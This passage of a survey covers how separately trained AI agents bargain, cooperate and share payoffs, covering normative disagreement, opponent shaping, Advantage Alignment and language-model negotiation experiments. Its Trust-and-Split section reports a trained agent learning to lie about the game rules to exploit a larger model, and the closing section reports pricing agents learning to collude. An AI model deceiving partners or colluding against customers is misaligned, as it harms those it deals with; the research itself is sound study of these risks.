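| Symmetric team policies | Each agent sees everyone's position | All agents use the symmetric design | No |
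| α-fair training | Training uses every agent's expected return | All accept one exponent and comparable units | No |
| Fair-efficient reward | Each agent knows the group's average reward | All adopt the reward | Usually not |
| Reputation | Agents see reputations and group labels, and observers see each action | All accept one public rule | Yes, if the agent that opts out needs others' help |
| Mediator | The mediator sees the game and everyone's payoffs | All accept its choice of leader and its transfers | Yes, if the developer rejects only the fairness goal; no, if its agent can ignore the mediator |

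Sharing a fairness goal doesn't protect agents from one that doesn't share it. In Cleanup, a selfish newcomer could exploit α-fair agents just as it could exploit inequality-averse ones, even though the α-fair agents would give little weight to its gains once it was rich. With the fair-efficient reward, agents that fell behind would compete harder, but they couldn't remove a selfish agent that was already occupying the shared resource.

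Under Stern Judging, an agent that never helps saves 1 per encounter but soon gets a bad reputation. Others can then refuse to help it without damaging their own reputations, and it misses out on 10 each time they do. This works only if the agent can't get rid of its bad reputation, for instance by returning under a new name.

Several of these methods also depend on agents reporting honestly. Jiang and Lu showed that agents can estimate the group's average reward by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, and do about as well as with the exact average. But as with inequality aversion, an agent could gain by understating its rewards to its neighbours or to a mediator. A platform that gives out the rewards itself can check these reports, but it can't check how much a reward is worth to a developer whose agent has goals outside the platform.

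## Separately trained agents that disagree about what is fair

Most of the methods in the previous section require every developer to accept the same fairness goal. Developers who work separately may choose different goals, each of them reasonable. Their agents can then end up with nothing, which is the worst outcome by any of those goals.

### One game with several fair answers

In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1 if both go to Bach, and each gets 2 if both go to Stravinsky. As before, players who go to different concerts get nothing. Suppose the players always meet, and a fraction p of their meetings are at Bach. The first player then averages 2 + 2p and the second 2 − p. The sum, 4 + p, is highest if they always choose Bach. The lower payoff, 2 − p, is highest if they always choose Stravinsky. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest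 at p = 1/2, which they can achieve by following a fair coin they both see.

| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 and 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Different concerts | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three arrangements has a principle behind it. Maximizing the sum counts a point equally no matter who receives it, maximizing the lowest payoff gives priority to the worse-off player, and maximizing the product avoids comparing one player's points with the other's. A fourth rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of its best possible payoff. Here it also leads to the coin, which gives both players 75% of that payoff.

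Stastny and colleagues list five properties that people might want from such a rule, and none of these four rules has them all. Maximising the product, for instance, can leave a player worse off after a change that only raises payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* calls choosing between the product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so a better learning algorithm won't settle it.

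Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when developers train their agents on incompatible welfare functions. If one agent maximises the sum of the payoffs and the other maximises the lowest payoff, one goes to Bach, the other goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing every night. This can happen even if neither developer is greedy. If the first player maximises the lowest payoff and the second maximises the sum, each goes to the concert that the other prefers, and both still get nothing.

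Symmetric games don't have this problem, because every impartial welfare function accepts the fair coin. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020) prove that if players in a repeated symmetric game find a pattern that maximises the sum of their payoffs and then rotate through its roles, they also maximise the lowest average payoff. Their learning algorithm uses this rotation and retaliates against players who depart from it. Players can't rotate roles this way in the asymmetric game, because no outcome pays the first player 1 and the second player 4.

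### Agents from separate training runs

To see how much this matters in practice, Stastny and colleagues trained two kinds of agents that are good at cooperating in social dilemmas. One kind uses LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method of opponent shaping, which means learning that takes into account how one's own actions change what the other agent learns. An ordinary policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats the other's policy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

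V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next step the other agent would take to raise its own payoff. That step depends partly on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can learn to influence it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, punishing defection makes the other agent learn to cooperate, and two LOLA agents can arrive at tit-for-tat. The method requires each agent to know the other's rewards and how it learns.

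The second kind is a tit-for-tat learner adapted from a 2017 method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. It learns a pair of cooperative policies that maximise a chosen welfare function, and a policy for punishing the other player. It follows its cooperative policy until it detects a defection. Some of these agents maximised the sum of payoffs. Others maximised the sum minus a penalty for the gap between the players' smoothed rewards. If we ignore the smoothing, this penalty leads to Stravinsky when the weight on the gap exceeds 1/3, because Bach adds 1 to the sum but creates a gap of 3.

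| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game (earlier called Coins), agents harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The asymmetric version has two coins on the grid at a time. The agents can take one only by stepping on it together, which benefits one agent more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the second coin. Always taking the shared coin maximises the agents' total reward, while norms that take inequality into account let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take its own coin instead.

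The researchers measured self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet partners from separate runs. They couldn't judge the results by one welfare function without taking a side, so they used a normalised score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated

(w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure))

and kept the highest value. Here w(failure) is the welfare when cooperation breaks down. In the asymmetric concert game, always meeting at Bach scores 1 because it's the best result by the sum, and never meeting scores 0. The score therefore shows whether the agents reached a deal that at least one norm recommends. It doesn't show whether they shared equally, since payoffs of 4 and 1 count as a complete success.

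In the two ordinary social dilemmas, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they followed the same welfare function, and much worse when they followed different ones.

LOLA agents had this problem even though they had no welfare function. Some pairs learned to meet at Bach and others at Stravinsky, so agents from different pairs often chose different concerts when matched with each other. If half the pairs had settled on each concert, half of all new pairings would fail. Developers therefore can't avoid the disagreement by leaving fairness out of the objective.

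Some experimental choices make the comparison between norms less reliable. In the asymmetric concert game, some tit-for-tat agents trained to maximise the sum learned to go to Stravinsky instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents settled close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled the ones slightly nearer the other outcome "utilitarian", so this comparison provides little evidence about different norms. The clash in the concert game follows directly from the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on these choices.

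### Agents that can switch norms

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The researchers gave the tit-for-tat learner a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different function in the set from its own, the learner picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of the functions would explain.

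If two agents accept the same two norms and both pick again whenever they disagree, they have a one-in-two chance of agreeing each time. If only one agent is flexible, it keeps picking until it picks its partner's norm. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable norm in common.

The table gives the normalised scores for the asymmetric Coin Game. Each row is one agent's norm and each column is its partner's.

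| | Sum | Inequality-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making either agent flexible recovers most of the lost score in the worst pairing, raising it from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. But the same two norms score 0.92 when the agents swap them. Disagreement probably hurts only if one agent breaks the other's rule. When the disadvantaged agent is inequality-averse, it sometimes takes its own coin, and a partner that maximises the sum treats this as defection and punishes it. When the norms are swapped, the disadvantaged agent never takes the coin, though its partner would allow it, so neither agent is punished.

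However, a flexible agent ends up following a rigid partner's norm. If developers know this, each has a reason to make its own agent rigid. Suppose the first developer can build either a flexible agent or one that always chooses Bach, and the second can build either a flexible agent or one that always chooses Stravinsky. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, the expected payoffs are as follows.

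| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First agent insists on Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each developer does best with a rigid agent if the other developer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. This is a game of Chicken, so the developers themselves face a bargaining problem. In the mixed equilibrium, each builds a rigid agent a third of the time, so in one pairing in nine both agents are rigid and get nothing.

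A cleverer agent can't fully escape this trade-off. Suppose the second player's norm is Stravinsky. If the first player could average more than 2 by insisting on Bach, it would have no reason to go along with Stravinsky, so that norm would no longer be an equilibrium. Likewise, a first player whose norm is Bach can't let its partner average more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. When these two agents play each other, they can therefore average at most 2 and 1, which is less in total than either concert gives. They would reach this limit if they both chose Bach a third of the time, both chose Stravinsky a third of the time and clashed the rest of the time. Any agent that gives way more than this is exploitable, and Stastny and colleagues note that this holds even if the agents can communicate.

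Agents that treat the other's norm as defection and punish it forever do even worse. In the concert game, each player's harshest punishment is to go to its own favourite concert, so agents that punish each other forever never meet.

Later work also suggests that inflexible agents do better. In the symmetric game, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs learning agents with agents that follow a fixed best-response rule and don't change their behaviour when they receive no reward, so the learners had to adapt to them. Something similar could happen between people and AI systems. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise that language models tend to concede, though this is a prediction rather than a result of its experiments.

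### Newer opponent-shaping methods

Researchers have since developed opponent-shaping methods that are simpler than LOLA or need less information about the other agent. They have mostly tested these methods on social dilemmas, where much the same outcome is best under every impartial norm.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces opponent shaping to a simple rule. If the interaction has gone well for an agent so far, the rule makes it more likely to choose actions with a positive advantage for the other agent, meaning actions that are better for the other agent than its average. If the interaction has gone badly, the agent becomes less likely to choose them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat. The agents also cooperated in the Coin Game without letting constant defectors exploit them.

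The same study includes a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items that one of them values at 5 and the other at 1. Suppose there are two items, and each agent prefers a different one. If both bid the maximum of 5 for everything, they split each item and earn 3 each. If each bids only for its preferred item, they earn 5 each. The second outcome is better whether judged by the sum of the payoffs, their product or the lowest payoff, so the agents have no disagreement about fairness to resolve.

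Duque and colleagues also prove that their shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. They present this as an advantage because the method doesn't disturb stable strategies. But in the asymmetric concert game, always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky are both equilibria. The method doesn't push a pair that has settled on one towards the other, so it wouldn't lead separately trained pairs to choose the same concert.

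Even the results on social dilemmas may be less reliable than they appear. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) closely reproduced LOLA's published payoffs, but could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's tit-for-tat policy in any of three runs under either of two payoff scales. It excluded that method and a related one, LOQA, from its tournament. Three runs are not many, and small differences in setup can cause a replication to fail.

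Shaping methods can also work badly together. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired agents trained by three methods in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents trained by a method called GS scored 0 against each other, and two trained by another method, SHAPER, scored about 16 each. A GS agent and a SHAPER agent scored 20 and 29. The scores therefore depended on which agents were paired, even without a dispute over norms.

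Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any explicit shaping method. Their agents use sequence models, which can adapt to a partner within a single game based on the history of play. Each agent spent half its training games with another learner and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out which kind of partner it faced. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents who their partners were, the agents learned to defect.

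The explanation resembles the trade-off between flexibility and exploitability. An agent that adapts quickly to its partner is open to extortion, and a new agent trained against such an agent learned to push it into unfair cooperation. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, which leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the asymmetric concert game, each agent would presumably push the other towards a different concert, but Weis and colleagues report no such test.

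The game of Chicken suggests what shaping might do when agents prefer different equilibria. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to play it. Without shaping, every pair settled on one of the two equilibria in which one player goes straight and the other swerves. Both players averaged 2 over ten runs, although their payoffs were unequal within each run. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The shaper avoided the coordination problem by imposing the equilibrium it preferred, which wouldn't work if both agents tried it. In the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, shaping raised both players' payoffs from 1.3 to about 3.96.

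None of these experiments pairs separately trained shapers in a bargaining problem where maximizing the sum of payoffs and maximizing the lowest payoff lead to different deals. The newer methods have improved on LOLA in social dilemmas, but whether they help with normative disagreement is still unknown.

### Language models and negotiation

Separately built language models learn from much of the same human writing, which might lead them to disagree less, but the evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models cooperated at least as much as people in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse in Bach or Stravinsky. Models could often predict a partner's move but did not act on the prediction. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents came close to perfect coordination in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely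 uncoordinated.

Differences between models can also help. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had models negotiate over shared resources. When their goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint result, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each negotiated with a copy of itself. This advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible. Joint efficiency doesn't measure how the agents shared the gains, but the result is evidence that agents from different developers don't always do worse together.

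Models may also coordinate with people by using cues that both sides notice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board, and both incur a penalty for every disk they disagree on. With k disks there are 2^k equilibria. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player when matched with recorded human choices.

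These studies don't isolate a conflict between welfare functions. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers, but its concert game gives the players payoffs of either 10 and 7 or 7 and 10, so choosing between these outcomes with a fair coin flip would satisfy every impartial norm.

Developers could instead agree on a procedure for reaching deals. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents propose agreements that the others can reject, and a training constraint encourages proposals that benefit everyone. This is meant to steer agents away from mutual defection in games like the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium there. The constraint wouldn't determine which of the two concerts the players attend, because both prefer attending either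 one together to going separately.

Alternating offers would narrow the choice further. Suppose two agents with the same discount factor γ take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each rejection delays the deal by one round. If the proposer's share is σ, the responder could get σ by waiting one round to make its own offer, so it accepts any share of at least γσ now. The proposer therefore keeps σ = 1 − γσ, which gives σ = 1/(1 + γ), or 52.6% when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution, though neither agent aims for it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* notes that no amount of training removes the first proposer's advantage.

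In the asymmetric concert game, very patient agents that bargained this way over how often to go to Bach would end up with payoffs close to 3 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. But either player's developer might refuse to use the procedure, because the first could hope for 4 from an agent that insists on Bach, and the second could hope for 2 from one that insists on Stravinsky.

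## Language models trained on their own reward

Unlike the Q-learners in earlier sections, which started with no experience of sharing, a language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing about bargaining, reciprocity and taking turns. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) finds that suitably calibrated models reproduce people's average behaviour in cooperation experiments, even without instructions to play a particular kind of person. But the most direct test so far suggests that norms learned from human writing don't protect language models from the mutual defection that simple learners often reach, at least when the models are small and train on their own reward.

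### Three games for language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt omits its name and labels the two actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one player than to the other, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. Each player asks for some number of each item. If there are q items of one type and the players ask for p₁ and p₂, player 1 gets

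q × p₁ / max(q, p₁ + p₂)

and player 2's share follows the same rule. With ten items, requests of 10 and 10 give each player five, while requests of 10 and 0 give everything to the player who asked.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two players divide ten coins, and each gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, so they can detect lies. On average, the two players get the winning hand equally often.

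The players do best if they report their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. The payoffs are then 100 and 0, which average 50 each over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, the payoffs are 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. In any single round, the player with the losing hand gains 5 by asking for everything and lowers the other player's payoff by 50.

In theory, cooperation isn't hard to sustain when the game repeats indefinitely. If one greedy request would end cooperation for good, a player who made it would gain 5 now and lose an expected 22.5 in each later round. That would leave the player worse off if the discount factor γ is above about 0.18, and Piche and colleagues trained their models on this game with γ at 0.96.

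### Multi-agent GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that developers often use to train language models. It scores an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Piche and colleagues adapted it to games with many rounds.

Their version plays K complete games with the same random draws, so every game has the same item values or hands. For each round of each game, it adds up the agent's own discounted rewards from that round onwards and subtracts the average of the same sum in the other K − 1 games. The result is the agent's estimated advantage, which determines whether training reinforces or discourages the text the agent wrote in that round.

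Suppose four games with the same hands give an agent returns of 60, 50, 40 and 50 from the first round. The first game's return is 13.3 above the average of the other three, so training reinforces what the agent wrote in that game. If the agent earned more there because it asked for more coins, it learns to ask for more coins.

In multi-agent GRPO, each agent applies this update to its own reward, so these models are independent learners, like the Q-learners. Each model learns by playing against itself, and training changes only a small set of added weights.

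### Greedy payoffs in all three games

Piche and colleagues trained open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Average rewards fell or rose to the greedy level in all three games for every model family.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to it. The models started with some tendency to cooperate, but training on their own reward removed it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would before their payoffs collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play.

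In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins, so their honesty no longer helped them share. They had little to gain from lying, because a greedy partner asks for everything no matter what it is told.

The models may end up greedy because they start out too forgiving. While a partner doesn't retaliate, greedy requests earn more than cooperative ones, so GRPO reinforces them. Once both agents are greedy, neither gains by cooperating alone. The known last round is a less likely explanation. In theory, it makes cooperation unravel from the end, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

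Two greedy agents earn the same average payoff, 27.5 per round in Trust-and-Split (55% of what they could earn) and 1 instead of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. This result is therefore evidence of lost welfare rather than of unfair shares. Over a short game, greedy play can even be slightly more equal than cooperation. If one agent gets seven of the ten winning hands, two cooperators end with 700 and 300, and two greedy agents with 365 and 185. The ratio of lowest to highest payoff is 0.43 for the cooperators and 0.51 for the greedy agents, though the unluckier agent earns far more when both cooperate.

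### Greedy agents and cooperative partners

Shares are unfair when an agent trained on its own reward plays a cooperative one. For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, two of these cooperative agents earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. When a cooperative agent played one trained on its own reward, the cooperative agent earned 17.5 and its partner earned 50.6.

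The pair earns 68.1 in total, more than the 55 that two greedy agents earn together. But the cooperator gets only about a quarter of that total, less than it would have earned by being greedy too. A developer who trains an agent to care about the joint total, but not to respond to greed, leaves it open to exploitation by a greedy partner.

General-purpose models can also be exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept widening.

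The trained agent exploited its partner partly by misstating the rules. With scissors against rock, for example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of checking them. Lying wins more coins against a partner that yields to the supposed winner, which probably explains why the agent learned to lie here and two greedy agents playing each other did not. A similar agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after roughly 150 steps, but Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once. They didn't test either model at higher reasoning effort, which might have helped it detect the false claims.

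A cooperative model can thus lose to an opponent trained against it, even if it does well against most partners. Other evidence ties learned social behaviour to the reward. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models played games such as Avalon, in which players hide their roles and vote. The models learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly included this influence.

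### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues use Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that Duque and colleagues developed for small neural networks. LOLA requires too much computation for a large model, but Advantage Alignment only changes the number that multiplies each policy-gradient update.

Let A₁(t) be agent 1's advantage in round t, meaning how much better its position is after that round's actions than it could expect on average. Let A₂(t) be the same for agent 2. Ordinary training weights agent 1's action by A₁(t). Advantage Alignment weights it by

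A₁(t) + κγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k and κ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent 1, and recent rounds count most.

Duque and colleagues derive this by assuming that agent 2 learns to maximise its own return and more often picks actions from which it expects high returns. Agent 1 can therefore encourage an action that helped it by treating agent 2 well afterwards, and discourage an action that hurt it by ensuring that agent 2 does not gain from it.

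Suppose κ is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round, in which agent 1's advantage was 2. Agent 1 can now take an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training would discourage this generous action. With the added term, the action's weight is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 3.86, so training encourages it. If the earlier advantage had been −2, the weight would be −5.86, and training would discourage the action more strongly than ordinary training does.

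The term has a weakness that resembles Goodhart's law. It multiplies the agent's past advantages by its partner's current one, so it is positive when both are negative. When κ was too high, agents could raise the term by making their own advantages negative. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest κ that reliably moved training away from greed.

### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in this way, with eight runs per game. Each agent played half its games against earlier versions of itself, which kept its opponents varied. The table gives average rewards per round. In Split No-Comm, "greedy" agents always ask for everything. In Trust-and-Split, they are agents trained with multi-agent GRPO.

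| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents earn more with each other than greedy agents do, and a greedy partner gains little from them. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to defect after their partner defected and to cooperate again when the partner did. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. Cooperation was its most profitable option because the fixed agent already retaliated against defection.

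Without the added term (κ = 0), all runs ended in greedy play, even with the other improvements in place. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

The averages in the table include some runs that failed completely. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy level, so the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Some failing runs began to produce text in the wrong format. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down. So far, the method has succeeded with language models only in one model family and in two-player games.

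### What kind of fairness it can deliver

Advantage Alignment has no fairness term. It rewards reciprocity, which leads to fair shares only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the partner can object. The last row of the table shows that an unconditional cooperator, which never objects, gets 102.7 in Split No-Comm while the Advantage Alignment agent gets 134. The cooperator does much better than the 68.3 it gets from a greedy agent, but the trained agent has learned that it can take more from a partner that never retaliates. Like any other selfish learner, it would have no reason to share with a partner that has no say in the outcome.

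Equal shares also depend on the symmetry of the games. In Trust-and-Split, the efficient rule gives all the coins to the player with the winning hand, which is fair in the long run only because the winning hand passes between the players. If one player always had it, giving that player all ten coins would maximise the sum of the payoffs (100 and 0), splitting the coins evenly would maximise their product (50 and 5), and giving that player one coin and the other player nine would maximise the lower payoff (10 and 9). Nothing in Advantage Alignment determines which of these principles to follow. The player who always had the losing hand would also have no selfish reason to give up its coins, so cooperation as the game defines it would probably fail.

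The method also doesn't compare the two players' payoffs. An advantage measures whether an agent is doing better than it expected, so an agent that has learned to expect very little can have a positive advantage when it gets slightly more. Two agents can be in a stable 90–10 split with both advantages near zero. The added term then has no effect, which is also why it can't move a pair from one concert to the other in the asymmetric concert game.

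*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, in which the term adds up the advantages of all the other agents. If things have gone well for an agent, the term therefore favours an action that raises a rich partner's reward by 4 and lowers a poor one's by 3. The term also uses the agent's overall past advantage, without recording which partner was responsible for it, so a partner that contributed nothing can share in the reward. Duque and colleagues report strong results in an apple-harvesting game with seven agents, five of them copies of the trained one, but they measured the copies' average return rather than how evenly the group shared.

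Training also requires every agent's advantages, which depend on every agent's rewards. A developer that trains both agents has this information. Two companies that train their agents separately would have to share their rewards or estimate them, which raises the same problems of trust as inequality aversion does. The finished model doesn't need the information, so a developer could train an agent against its own partners and then deploy it among strangers. It is less certain that the learned reciprocity would carry over to strangers with different goals, because Piche and colleagues tested their agents only on the games used in training.

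### Turn-taking by general-purpose models

Most language models that people use have not been trained on these games. How they share depends on their general training and the prompt.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky, which it calls by its older name, Battle of the Sexes. The game had payoffs of 10 and 7 and lasted ten rounds. The models were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

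GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round against a partner that alternated between the two options, so the two made the same choice in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, whereas each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had alternated with its partner. GPT-4's strategy was unfair to the partner and also lowered its own score.

When the researchers asked the model to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards. It began to alternate when they asked it to make this prediction before choosing its own move. In an experiment with 195 people, this change of prompt also improved coordination and raised the people's scores. A language model can therefore play unfairly because it fails to use what it can predict, as well as because of its goals.

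Current models may not share GPT-4's failure to take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still uses GPT-4 as its example of this failure. Claude 3.5's near-perfect coordination in *FAIRGAME* does not show that it takes turns, because the score counts matching choices, and two models that always chose the same player's favourite would match perfectly.

### Sharing by current models

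*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* provides broader evidence on newer models. Cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between releases from the same developer. They rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from about 50% to 1.5% over several releases of OpenAI's small models. If these models all learned from similar human writing, that writing doesn't determine how cooperative a model will be.

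Sharing is partly separate from cooperation, since models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not consistently demand less for themselves. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, close to what people offer. In the Nash demand game, they asked for only 32% to 41%. Two agents that each asked for 41% would get equal shares but leave 18% unclaimed, like the population in the evolutionary models where everyone demands 3 out of 10. The figures for individual frontier models are rough, because each model played only one trial per combination of game and opponent, and only against fixed strategies.

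Instructions and rules also affect whether models cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When the games lasted a single round, the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then had the models play repeatedly with the same partner, let them hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, or let them agree on contracts with payments between players. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

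| Rules | Average of all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 |

Contracts produced the most welfare, but also the widest range of payoffs. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which was possible only at others' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Repetition produced less welfare but much more even payoffs. These figures are each model's averages over many opponents and games, so they don't show the gap within any one pair. Part of the range reflects GPT-4o's weak play.

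Tewolde and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasons the players gave for their choices. Self-interest was the most common reason, and a dislike of inequality almost never appeared. Since the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, these results aren't evidence about how they would behave under other instructions. But they suggest that the cooperation in these experiments came mainly from the rules, and that models following a selfish instruction gave little independent weight to equal shares.

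## Evidence from markets and shared networks

In most of the experiments so far, the agents affected only each other. Agents that set prices also affect customers, and agents that trade or send data on behalf of different people may meet others that are stronger or follow different rules. Most of the evidence on these cases comes from simulations, but some comes from German petrol prices and an office market in which AI agents traded real belongings.

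### Q-learners that set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each using a Q-learner to set its price. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Customers buy from whichever seller suits them better, or buy nothing if both charge too much. If the sellers competed only once, each would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium, the competitive benchmark. A company that owned both products would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

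Each learner could pick any of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its state was both sellers' prices from the previous period. Its reward was its own profit, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, which is 0% when the sellers earn competitive profits and 100% when they earn monopoly profits. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and it was 85% in the combination they studied most closely.

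High prices could also result from poor learning. Weisbuch's agents, for example, kept demanding too little because they had almost stopped exploring. To check for this, Calvano and colleagues removed the learners' memory, so that a seller couldn't react to a price cut, and prices were then close to the competitive level. When they made the learners short-sighted, with γ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The high prices therefore depended on memory and patience, which is consistent with the folk theorem.

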